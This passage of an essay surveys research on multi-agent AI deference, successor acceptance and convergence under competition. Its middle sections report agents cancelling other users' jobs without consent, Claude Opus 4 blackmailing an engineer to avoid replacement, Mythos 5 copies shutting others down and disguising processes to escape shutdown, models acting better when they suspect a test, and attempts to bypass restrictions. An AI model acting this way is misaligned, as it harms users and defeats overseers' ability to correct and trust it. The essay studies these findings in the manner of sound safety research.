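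Agents built on different companies' models responded to the conflict differently, so one company's models are a poor guide to how another's will behave. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Agents built on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and those built on its Opus 5 never did.

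Episodes with these takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them, perhaps because an agent had at least decided which jobs should run. Agents can therefore produce more total value as a group by overriding each other, but some users would find that other people's agents had cancelled their work without asking.

Many agents did nothing, especially in large groups. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. An agent that never acts leaves the budget to the others without having judged that their users' jobs are more important. Someone who looked only at which agents ended up with the budget could mistake this for a group that had settled on the best jobs.

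Paliskara and colleagues also found a way to get agents to yield for better reasons. In another scenario, four users each wanted a repair to a shared program before a release deadline, but there wasn't time to test and include all four. Teams of Opus 5 agents captured 81% of the value of the best feasible plan, and teams of Sonnet 5 agents captured 78%. A single agent serving all four users captured 92% with Opus 5 and 93% with Sonnet 5. The teams rarely put the most valuable repairs first.

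The researchers then gave every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent, which dropped the repair at the bottom of the list in its first message. Teams of both models rose to 97%, although the researchers ran only five episodes of each scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority.

As in the tournaments, some users didn't get what they wanted. But here a person responsible for the release had chosen the criterion, and it measured the value of the repairs. The agents were able to give way, and mainly lacked a ranking they all recognized. This suggests that agents working for one organization could converge on good decisions fairly easily if someone there can say what counts as good. Rivals that answer to different governments or companies may have no such person.

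### Accepting a successor

Being replaced tests a model's willingness to yield more than losing a tournament does, because the loser of a tournament gives up only a task. In theory, a model that cared only about its goals would have no reason to resist a more capable successor with the same goals, since it would expect the successor to achieve more of them.

Anthropic tested a very similar case in 2025. The Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic's report on the model, describes a test in which Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail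 or accepting replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) extended the test to 16 models from several developers. It separately varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the company was about to replace the model. The models hardly ever misbehaved when neither was true, but Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs when both were. Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced only replacement, including replacement by a successor with the same goals.

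Anthropic offered two possible explanations for this last result. The models may have placed some value on their own survival, or they may have doubted that the successor shared their goals. A model that valued its own survival would resist even a successor it knew to be better, while one that doubted the successor's goals might yield if it could check them. The second explanation would make this another case of the verification problem that rivals face when they read each other's code.

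Newer models seem to behave much better. The New Claw Times reports that Anthropic addressed the blackmail and sabotage by teaching Claude ethical reasoning, using stories about AIs that behave admirably and documents about the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes an audit of about 2,900 simulated sessions, in which another model scored Mythos 5 on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including unprompted self-preservation. Scores for harmful actions that the model took on its own initiative were very low, and similar to those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

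The audit covered a wide variety of scenarios, however, and most probably had nothing to do with replacement, so a low average could hide worse behaviour in the few that did. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% where it stated that it was being evaluated. Mythos 5 mentions the possibility of a test more often than Mythos Preview does, so some of its good behaviour in audits may not carry over to real use.

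Anthropic saw Mythos 5 behave quite differently in a faulty setup where many copies shared computing resources. Many shut down others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by disguising their processes. Some wrongly believed that a filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them because of certain words. As in the shared codebase, the agents misunderstood why something was interfering with their work. They may have been trying to protect unfinished tasks rather than to ensure their own survival.

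Records from ordinary use are more reassuring. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that when the company monitored the model's use inside the company, it found attempts to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. The model made these attempts to complete a user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. The rate for Mythos 5 was similar.

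The company had already decided which model should continue, and these tests measured whether the model being replaced would resist. This is selection by the owners, in the terms used earlier. None of the tests gave a model evidence about its successor's performance and asked it to choose which of the two should continue. A model that has learned to accept the company's decisions might accept a worse successor just as readily.

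## Can AI systems tell which of them is better, and do they follow it?

To defer to another system for good reasons, a system has to recognize that the other is more likely to be right, and then act on that. These are separate abilities, and if either fails, the best member's answer goes unused. Researchers can distinguish the two failures by telling the group which member is best. If the group then does as well as that member, it had only failed to recognize who was best. If it still does worse, it isn't acting on that information.

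Pappu, El and colleagues ran this test with teams of four language models in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026). Each model first answered alone. The team then talked for four rounds and chose its final answer by majority vote.

### Naming the expert

In two of the tasks, which come from research on human teams, the team has to rank 15 items by how useful they would be for survival after a crash landing on the Moon or when adrift after a yacht fire. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it the official reasons behind the correct ranking. They compared four conditions: no model had these reasons, one model had them but the team didn't know which, one model had them and the team knew which, and the expert answered alone.

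Each ranking's score was the total number of places its items were from their correct positions. On the Moon task, experts working alone were off by about 15 places. Teams that didn't know who the expert was were off by 25.1, and teams that did know were off by 25.4. Knowing who the expert was made almost no difference, and the yacht task gave a similar result. Knowing helped more in a third exercise, about choosing a student president, but the teams still did worse than the expert.

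Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself wasn't the problem. The wording of the instructions wasn't the problem either. The team already had instructions to adopt the expert's ranking and avoid averaging. An automated search for a better prompt for the Moon task ended with one that included the instruction to "copy the expert exactly", but the team's error was still 16.8, against 13.6 for the expert. Human teams, however, usually match their expert once they know who it is. But the models in these exercises, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, were small and are now old.

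Pappu and colleagues also tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. Here the expert was whichever model did best on the question at hand. They measured the team's shortfall as

(*best* − *team*) / *best*,

where *best* is the share of questions that at least one member got right alone. A team that always followed the right member would have a shortfall of zero.

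| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right | Share of shortfall closed by naming the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% | 55% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% | 80% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% | 41% |
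| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% | 75% |

Teams that didn't know who their expert was fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the shortfall was (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%. Teams that did know fell short by 24% on that benchmark and by about 4% to 7% on the other four. The paper's headline result is the 6.3% to 41.1% range, which its conclusion incorrectly applies to teams that knew who the expert was.

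Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is acting on expertise, which fits the results on the survival tasks. On three of the five benchmarks, however, naming the expert closed more than half of the shortfall, so recognizing the expert was the larger problem there. With 100 questions per benchmark, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Some of the remaining failures may occur because the agents have no way to recognize the expert. If four models guess at a multiple-choice question, one may be right by luck, and nothing in its reasoning would show the others that they should follow it. The researchers could name the expert only because they had the answer key. Teams beat their best single model only when they were told who the expert was, and then on four of the five benchmarks.

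### Compromise and confidence

To find out why teams ignored experts they could identify, Pappu and colleagues had another model label what each agent did in the conversations. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit should not move up the list because the team was on the sunlit side and the spacesuits controlled their own temperature. Another agent called these points valid but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

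Teams that compromised more did worse. The correlation between compromise and shortfall was 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the student president task, but it wasn't statistically significant on the yacht task. Teams did better when the other agents adopted the expert's view. The shortfall also grew as teams went from two agents to eight, since each extra agent added another uninformed opinion. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable is part of the cause, but they didn't test this.

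The same habit offered some protection against sabotage. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result got only slightly worse. Limiting every member's influence loses some of what an expert could contribute, but it also reduces the damage a saboteur can do. Rival AI systems would have to weigh both effects, since the system that looks most expert might be trying to mislead them.

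In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and estimated how much each agent's initial belief contributed to the final one. The result looks like the opposite of averaging, because influence was concentrated in a few agents, chiefly those more confident than the rest. In one example, the most confident agent was right and persuaded most of the others to abandon a wrong answer.

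The type of question may explain the difference. A group can compromise on a ranking by placing an item halfway between two proposals, but it can't compromise between multiple-choice answers B and D. Pappu and colleagues analysed only conversations about rankings, so their evidence for compromise may not apply to other decisions. In both experiments, groups failed to weigh opinions reliably by their quality. In the experiment by Bause and colleagues, confident agents tended to be more competent, so following them helped, but a confident agent that is wrong can win over a group in the same way.

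Groups more easily follow a member who can demonstrate that an answer is correct. The speed tests that some Mythos 5 agents agreed to run had this advantage because every agent could check the result, whereas an expert's judgement about a heating unit is harder to check.

### When deference is rational

Averaging isn't always a mistake. Imagine that the northern and coastal grid systems both forecast tomorrow's peak demand. The northern system's typical error is 100 megawatts and the coastal system's is 150, and their errors are independent. The typical error of the average of the two forecasts is

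√(100² + 150²) / 2 ≈ 90 megawatts.

The average is better than the northern forecast alone because the errors sometimes cancel. If the coastal system's typical error were 200 megawatts, the average would typically be off by about 112, and the coastal system would do better to adopt the northern forecast. When the errors are independent, averaging beats the better forecast only if the worse system's typical error is less than √3, or about 1.7, times the better system's.

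Bause and colleagues prove a general version of this for forecasts stated as probabilities. The expected squared error of a group's weighted average forecast equals the weighted average of its members' squared errors, minus a term that measures how far apart their forecasts are. A group that follows one member doesn't get this reduction in error, so that member has to be accurate enough to make up for it.

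An unequal weighting can do better. If the northern forecast has a typical error of 100 megawatts and the coastal forecast 200, the best combination gives the northern forecast 80% of the weight and the coastal forecast 20%, which reduces the typical error to about 89 megawatts. So even a clearly worse system can improve the combined forecast.

This changes when the two systems make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same records. The coastal forecast adds less as their errors become more correlated. Once the correlation reaches 0.5 (100/200), the best weight for the coastal forecast is zero, and the coastal system should defer completely.

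The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski recommend complete deference to a genuine authority. Pappu and colleagues draw on their view that an expert's judgement should replace a layperson's own reasoning, not just be weighed alongside it. This is good advice when the expert has already taken into account everything the layperson knows, as in the survival tasks, where the expert had all the special information. The forecasting example suggests that deference works less well when each party has some evidence of its own.

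A group that relies on one member also has to pick the right one. Suppose five agents each specialize in a fifth of the questions, and each question has four possible answers. The specialist gives the right answer a 90% probability, and the other four agents give every answer 25%. By Bause and colleagues' formula, following one agent beats averaging if the group picks the specialist more than about 32% of the time. That threshold is low, but the other four agents in this example are openly uncertain. Picking one of them would do more damage if they were confidently wrong.

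### Sharing conclusions or sharing facts

Agents can defer sensibly to each other's conclusions and still miss the answer. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) give an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the customer received. Given what it knows, each agent is right to put the chance of a match at 50%. Any weighted average of their estimates is still 50%, but the second agent can settle the question with one message telling the first which connector arrived.

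In the tests with more complicated orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the product details did so in all 60.

Sometimes probabilities are enough. If two agents start from 50% and each concludes from an independent sensor that a machine has a 70% chance of being faulty, the correct combined estimate is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. Averaging would give 70%. But the agents can combine their estimates this way only if they know their evidence is independent, and they may have to discuss it to find that out.

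Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, group tasks in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong answer and the right one depends on facts that only some members have. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks.

In one scenario, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that West City and East Town each have supplies or shelter. One agent also knows that the river is just below the West City bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the East Town tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves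 the driveway to North Hill.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. In further tests on three of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3%. Telling them to share all their information raised this to 46.7%, and making each agent state all its facts before the discussion raised it to 96.7%. So the agents could use the facts once they had them, but they often failed to mention their own facts or settled on an answer before anyone had asked for them.

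Adding one agent told to disagree also raised accuracy, to 49.2%, but groups with more than one such agent did less well. Human groups also struggled with the same three tasks, scoring 38.5%.

Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. For most of the models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of episodes, below the 50% expected by chance, because the discussion led them to the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes.

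The agents in these tests are equally good, but each knows something the others don't, and the group has to let one member's fact outweigh an apparent consensus. Rival systems would face the same problem whenever the system with the worst overall record had the decisive fact.

Trusting a lone source is a mistake if it is lying, so Anthropic ran a second test in which an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

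An agent that was simply more trusting would do better on the hidden profiles and worse with the lying scout. Mythos 5 did well on both, which suggests it was better at judging which reports to believe.

### A track record in another domain

Past performance is the obvious evidence for deciding whom to follow, but it may not apply to the task at hand. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested how well models use such evidence. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on it, check its work or pay for a backup. Each scenario states all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every stage.

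In one scenario, a partner does three jobs: one in domain X, one in domain Y and a final one in X. It has a 70% chance of being good at each, independently of the other. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. If the first X job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5%.

A software update may then change the partner's ability in X, which lowers this probability to 72.5%. That gives the partner a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the final job. A failure would lose 12 units, so relying on the partner has an expected loss of 3.18. That is less than the 3.5 a backup would cost, so the model should rely on the partner. If the first X job had failed, the expected loss would have been 5.88 and the backup would have been the better choice.

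The result of the Y job makes no difference to this decision because the scenario makes the two abilities independent. Even if the partner has just failed at Y, its chance of succeeding at X is still 73.5%. Real abilities are often correlated, so success at one task may be some evidence about another, but how much depends on the pair of tasks. The northern grid system's good forecasts in mild weather may be only weak evidence that its forecasts in storms will be good, and they are no evidence of how much avoiding a blackout is worth.

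OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of them. They generally noticed the evidence but often responded to it badly, for instance by paying for more protection than a single failure justified.

They also bought tests they didn't need. In 17 scenarios, no result of the available tests could have improved later decisions, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 15 of them. In 15 other scenarios, the best opening move was to accept a small initial loss to learn how good a partner was through ordinary work, and Sonnet 5 chose it only once. If rival systems behave this way, they may test each other often and still learn less than they could.

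These scenarios are easier than real life in one respect. The models didn't have to estimate how reliable success and failure are as evidence, but two AI systems meeting for the first time would.

### Whose answer is it?

A system might also judge an answer by where it came from. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on questions with one correct answer. Each model also saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. When the participants had no group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

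Labels changed how often models followed a wrong majority, even when the labels were meaningless. Models assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong Green majority only 4.2% of the time. When the labels named real model families, the models followed a majority from OpenAI's GPT family 6.9% of the time, less often than an unlabelled one. They followed a majority from their own family slightly more often than an unlabelled one, but that increase could have been chance.

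A model that rejects a wrong answer because of its source is using poor judgement, since it would presumably reject right answers from that source too. A correct answer from an outsider could even make the model more likely to follow a wrong majority. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, the model followed it 16.7% of the time if nobody dissented, and 21.4% of the time if one participant from the other group gave the right answer. Among rival systems, this could lead each developer's models to agree with each other and ignore a better answer from elsewhere.

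The effects were modest, however, and most disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Agents handling important decisions would normally do that.

A system might favour itself more than any other source. Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and earlier studies found that these judges favour their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* describes related findings that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. A system with this bias would be a poor judge of a contest between itself and a rival.

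In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the apparent bias is ordinary error. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by accident. To check this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it wasn't favouring itself.

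Uncertainty of this kind accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On a set of reading questions, for example, one Llama model gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being better, 7.6 percentage points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. The model therefore showed no favouritism towards its own answers.

This is only partly reassuring, because a weaker system most needs to defer on questions it can't answer, and it is least reliable at judging other systems' answers to those questions. Removing self-preference entirely would not solve that problem.

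### Do stronger models defer better?

Stronger models seem better at some of this, but the improvement is uneven. Mythos 5 had a large lead in the hidden-profile test, and Anthropic found that models with greater general ability did better on it. Li and colleagues tested older models and found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of its copies would do. In groups, some versions of GPT-5 did no better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1%.

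The models' scores varied similarly in the scenarios about imperfect partners. GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfect, but another recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, made every choice correctly in only 74.7% of them. A model that is good at one kind of work isn't necessarily good at deciding whom to rely on.

Greater ability may even strengthen a model's bias towards its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues compared six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on open-ended questions. Overall, the larger models were less likely to choose their own answer when it was worse. But after the correction for uncertainty, the three smallest models showed no self-preference, while the other three favoured their own answers by 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points, from smallest to largest. The models are old and the comparison used only one set of questions, so the pattern may not hold for current systems.

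Anthropic concluded that every model it tested understood, in the abstract, that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but that the models didn't act on this unless prompted. If that is right, developers may be able to improve deference by training models to ask what others know and to check it, without waiting for more intelligent models. Simple instructions have had limited success. The GPT-4.1 groups still missed more than half of the answers after being told to share everything.

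The most relevant experiment for rival systems would group current models from different developers, make one clearly better at the task, and show the others its track record but not the answer key. Pappu and colleagues came closest, but they used older models and named the expert instead of showing its track record. The hidden-profile groups were copies of a single model, with no competing interests and little reason to distrust each other.

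## Does competition drive systems towards one best approach?

Systems that can't judge their rivals may still end up alike, because their owners can copy whichever one wins and shut down the rest. The failures of recognition and deference in the experiments above wouldn't prevent this kind of selection, which only requires someone to act on the result. Whether it leaves one approach or several depends on the kind of contest, and especially on whether any approach beats all the others.

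### When there is a best approach

Testing forecasts always gives a ranking, because each grid system's error depends on its own method and the weather, not on its rivals. If the northern system beats the coastal one and the coastal one beats the inland one, the northern system must also beat the inland one. Rivals that act against each other can break this pattern, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, bid against each other to sell the grid's spare power. In head-to-head trials, A earns $3,000 a day more than B, B earns $3,000 more than C, and C earns $1,000 more than A.

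*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that results like these always split into a transitive part and a cyclic part when one side's gain is the other's loss. In the transitive part, each player has a rating, and its margin over an opponent is the difference between their ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses cancel out.

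A program's rating is its average margin against the whole field, counting zero for a match against itself. In thousands of dollars, A's rating is (0 + 3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B's is (−3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0, and C's is (1 − 3 + 0)/3 = −2/3. The cyclic part is what remains of each margin after subtracting the difference between the two programs' ratings.

| Match | Actual margin | Margin the ratings predict | Left over |
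|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| B against C | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| C against A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

Program A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, so A would beat C by 6 if the contest were purely transitive. Instead, C beats A by 1. These results can be split into a ranking and a pure cycle. The ranking puts A first and C last, with 2/3 between neighbours. In the cycle, each program beats the next by 7/3, a much larger margin. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same split to the preferences that developers use to train language models, and proves that the split is unique for a given set of players.

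The ranking can change with the set of programs entered. If someone enters a second copy of C, the ratings become 1/4 for A, 3/4 for B and −1/2 for each C. B now ranks first, although no program has changed. Copying software is nearly free, so a developer could skew a league table of AI systems this way. Balduzzi and colleagues compare whole populations with a measure that doesn't change when duplicates are added.

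They also point out that an agent that seems to lose to everything may be part of a cycle that nobody has seen yet. If only A and B had entered, B would have looked worthless, but it is the only one of the three that beats C. A system that gives way after losing to one rival could be the one best able to beat the next.

### What selection does with a cycle

The replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary biology, describes how successful types spread. Let *x*ᵢ be program *i*'s share of all the copies in use, *f*ᵢ its average margin against the current mix of programs, and *F* the average of those margins over all the copies. Then

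d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *F*).

A program becomes more common if it does better than average and less common if it does worse. The more copies there already are, the faster the change.

In a transitive contest, *f*ᵢ − *F* is the program's rating minus the average rating. The ratio between two programs' shares therefore grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their ratings. As the convergence argument predicts, the top-rated program eventually takes over completely, however rare it was at the start.

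With the three bidding programs, by contrast, their shares stay constant under selection only if A has 3/7 of the copies, B has 1/7 and C has 3/7. From any other mix of all three, the shares cycle. When A is common, C spreads by beating it, then B spreads by beating C, and A returns by beating B. Over many cycles, the average shares are again 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7, so C is as common as A in the long run despite ranking last.

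The loop repeats exactly only because gains and losses are equal. In a symmetrical rock-paper-scissors contest where a win adds more than a loss takes away, the swings die down and all three types persist in steady shares. If a loss takes away more than a win adds, the swings grow until one type after another nearly disappears.

When the number of copies is limited, a program can also die out by chance while it is rare. B is the most likely to die out because it is usually the rarest. Once it does, no remaining program can beat C, so C takes over. Selection would then have produced a single approach, the one with the worst average record.

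Owners may not wait for gradual growth. If they always installed whatever beat the current leader, they would replace A with C, C with B and B with A, ending up back where they began.

### Fewer cycles near the top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that skill level beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, and widest among mediocre players. It narrows again near the tip because results there depend mostly on skill rather than style.

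To check this, the researchers collected about 1,000 computer players for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. They varied how far ahead the players searched and added some randomness so that equally strong players would play differently. The shape appeared in all the real games they examined, but the strongest players of tiny-board Go still needed more than one style.

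They also proved that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, the strategies identify themselves by their opening moves, and a prearranged table then determines which one deliberately loses. Nobody plays like that, so the proof is a poor guide to contests between serious players.

In an experiment more relevant to AI systems, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a group of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the current group on average, so that progress wouldn't come too easily. Small groups cycled through strategies. Above a critical size, nearly all the groups in the real games reached the best strategies, because a new strategy could no longer join by exploiting one opponent's weakness.

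The researchers then tried two artificial games. In one, results depended only on each strategy's rating, and even a group of one reached the top. In the other, each strategy was a point on a disc and beat the points up to half a turn away in one direction. No group was large enough to stop the strategies from cycling in that game.

If most competition between AI systems has the spinning-top shape, capable systems should meet few cycles, which supports the prediction that they would converge. But Czarnecki and colleagues found an exception in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide a fixed budget among several areas, and whoever spends more on an area wins it. With ten coins and three areas, a division of 4, 3 and 3 loses to 0, 5 and 5, and every other fixed division also loses to at least one alternative. Strong players have to switch unpredictably among many divisions, and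 the number they need grows with the level of play.

The range of good approaches to forecasting demand narrows as systems improve. Guarding many computers with a limited security budget is more like Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. No fixed division is always best, because an attacker can target whichever computers the defender neglected. So AI systems could converge in how they forecast while remaining varied, or deliberately unpredictable, in how they attack and defend.

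### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had to deal with cycles when it built AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. A common training method is self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that self-play produced highly rated programs that tended to forget how to beat their earlier versions.

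DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how a program drops some good strategies early because they take longer to learn. They then look even less effective because the program has stopped practising them. Arthur found a similar lock-in among competing technologies, but here it happens within one system's training.

DeepMind's solution was to train its agents in a league. Three main agents, one for each of the game's factions, trained against all past players and tried to beat everyone. Nine other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses, three in the main agents and six in the league as a whole. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters so they would keep finding different strategies, and it used records of human games to stop the main agents from abandoning unusual openings.

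After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 distinct players, and AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues calculated which mix of players would be hardest to exploit. It consisted mostly of recent players, which suggests that the league was making progress and rarely cycling back to earlier strategies. One player entered the mix on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players completely dominated it.

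Later strategies did replace earlier ones, as the convergence argument implies. But AlphaStar's league made this progress partly because its designers devoted resources to agents whose role was to be different. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved on that league, partly by training better exploiters. Market competition wouldn't necessarily support agents like these, which help others improve without winning much themselves.

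### Digital Red Queen

A recent experiment tested convergence more directly by running the same competition in Core War many times from different starting points. Core War is a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. In Coding Horror's *Core War*, the programmer Jeff Atwood compares its three main strategies to rock-paper-scissors. Paper warriors fill the memory with copies of themselves, rock warriors scatter illegal instructions through it, and scissors warriors search for the enemy before attacking.

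*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. The title refers to biology's Red Queen hypothesis, that species must keep adapting just to keep up with competitors that are also adapting. In the first round, the researchers evolved a warrior to beat a human-written one. In each later round, they evolved a new one to do well against all the earlier champions at once. They ran this process 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior.

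A single round produced specialists. The researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. At least one evolved warrior could beat or draw with 96.3% of the human-written warriors when each was matched with its best opponent, but the average evolved warrior could do so with only 27.9%. Beating one opponent was therefore poor evidence that a warrior was good in general.

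More rounds made the warriors more general. The researchers tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors, and the share that the champions beat or drew with rose as the rounds went on. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-written warriors and drew with another 4%.

The champions from different runs also became more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues measured by how well each warrior scored against each of the human-written ones. The variation in the champions' code between runs, measured with a model that turns text into numbers, stayed about the same throughout. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, the company's summary of its study with MIT, compares this similar behaviour from different code to birds and bats evolving wings separately.

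Kumar and colleagues stress that the convergence was weak. It didn't appear in every run, and they could detect it only by combining many runs. The trend was also slowing, and if that pattern continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within each run, champions changed less and less from round to round, but they partly expected this, because each new champion made up a smaller share of the next one's opponents.

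The measure of behaviour is also limited because it records results, not tactics. Two warriors that beat nearly everyone would look almost identical even if they fought in completely different ways. Kumar and colleagues' pictures of battles between evolved warriors show a variety of strategies. All the runs also used the same language model and instructions, which could have made their warriors more alike regardless of competition.

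So the experiment supports a modest version of the prediction, in which competitors become somewhat more alike in what they can achieve but stay different internally. Anything the contest doesn't test can vary, and for AI systems that could include their values.

### Why a longer history reduced cycling

Kumar and colleagues also varied how many earlier champions each new warrior had to face. They counted cycles, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, and found 77% fewer when new warriors faced the last ten champions instead of only the last one. Facing earlier champions as well prevents a warrior from succeeding by reviving an old strategy that one of them would have defeated.

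Remembering past opponents helps only if a single strategy can beat most of them. In pure rock-paper-scissors, each move beats only one of the three, so a longer history doesn't help. Core War is less restrictive because one program can combine strategies. One of the evolved warriors, for instance, both copied itself and bombed its opponents.

If a new AI system only has to beat the current leader, as in the three owners' bidding contest, the lead may keep rotating indefinitely. If it must also beat many past winners, the contest is more likely to reward general ability. Someone then has to keep those past winners available for testing after everyone has stopped using them.

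### Keeping the best of each kind

Within each round, Kumar and colleagues used MAP-Elites to stop the best warrior from taking over. This search method keeps the best solution of each behavioural type. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced it as a way to show people what is possible across a range of designs, as well as to find good ones.

The researchers sorted warriors into a grid by how many processes they started and how much of the memory they used. Each cell held one warrior. At each step, the method picked a warrior at random, had the language model modify it, and ran the new version to see how it behaved and how well it fought. The new version took the cell matching its behavior if that cell was empty or held a weaker warrior. A warrior therefore competed for a place only with others of its own type.

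To test whether this mattered, the researchers put all the warriors in a single cell, so that only the best one survived. The search then found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. This is probably because a poor warrior of an unusual type can be a small change away from a very good one, and a search that keeps only the current best discards it before that change can happen. Keeping different types of warriors thus helps the search find a single good program, which is separate from any benefit of having different systems work as a team.

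The grid also showed that the best tactic depended on what else a warrior did. Warriors that started many processes did best overall, since an opponent had to stop every process to win. Among warriors that started few, the better ones spread across more of the memory.

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best solutions of different behavioural types are likely to share much of their underlying description, just as successful species share many features. This is almost the opposite of the pattern in Core War, where warriors with similar results had different code. Two AI systems that look alike at one level may therefore differ at another, so anyone who says that systems have converged has to specify the level.

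### When the test changes too

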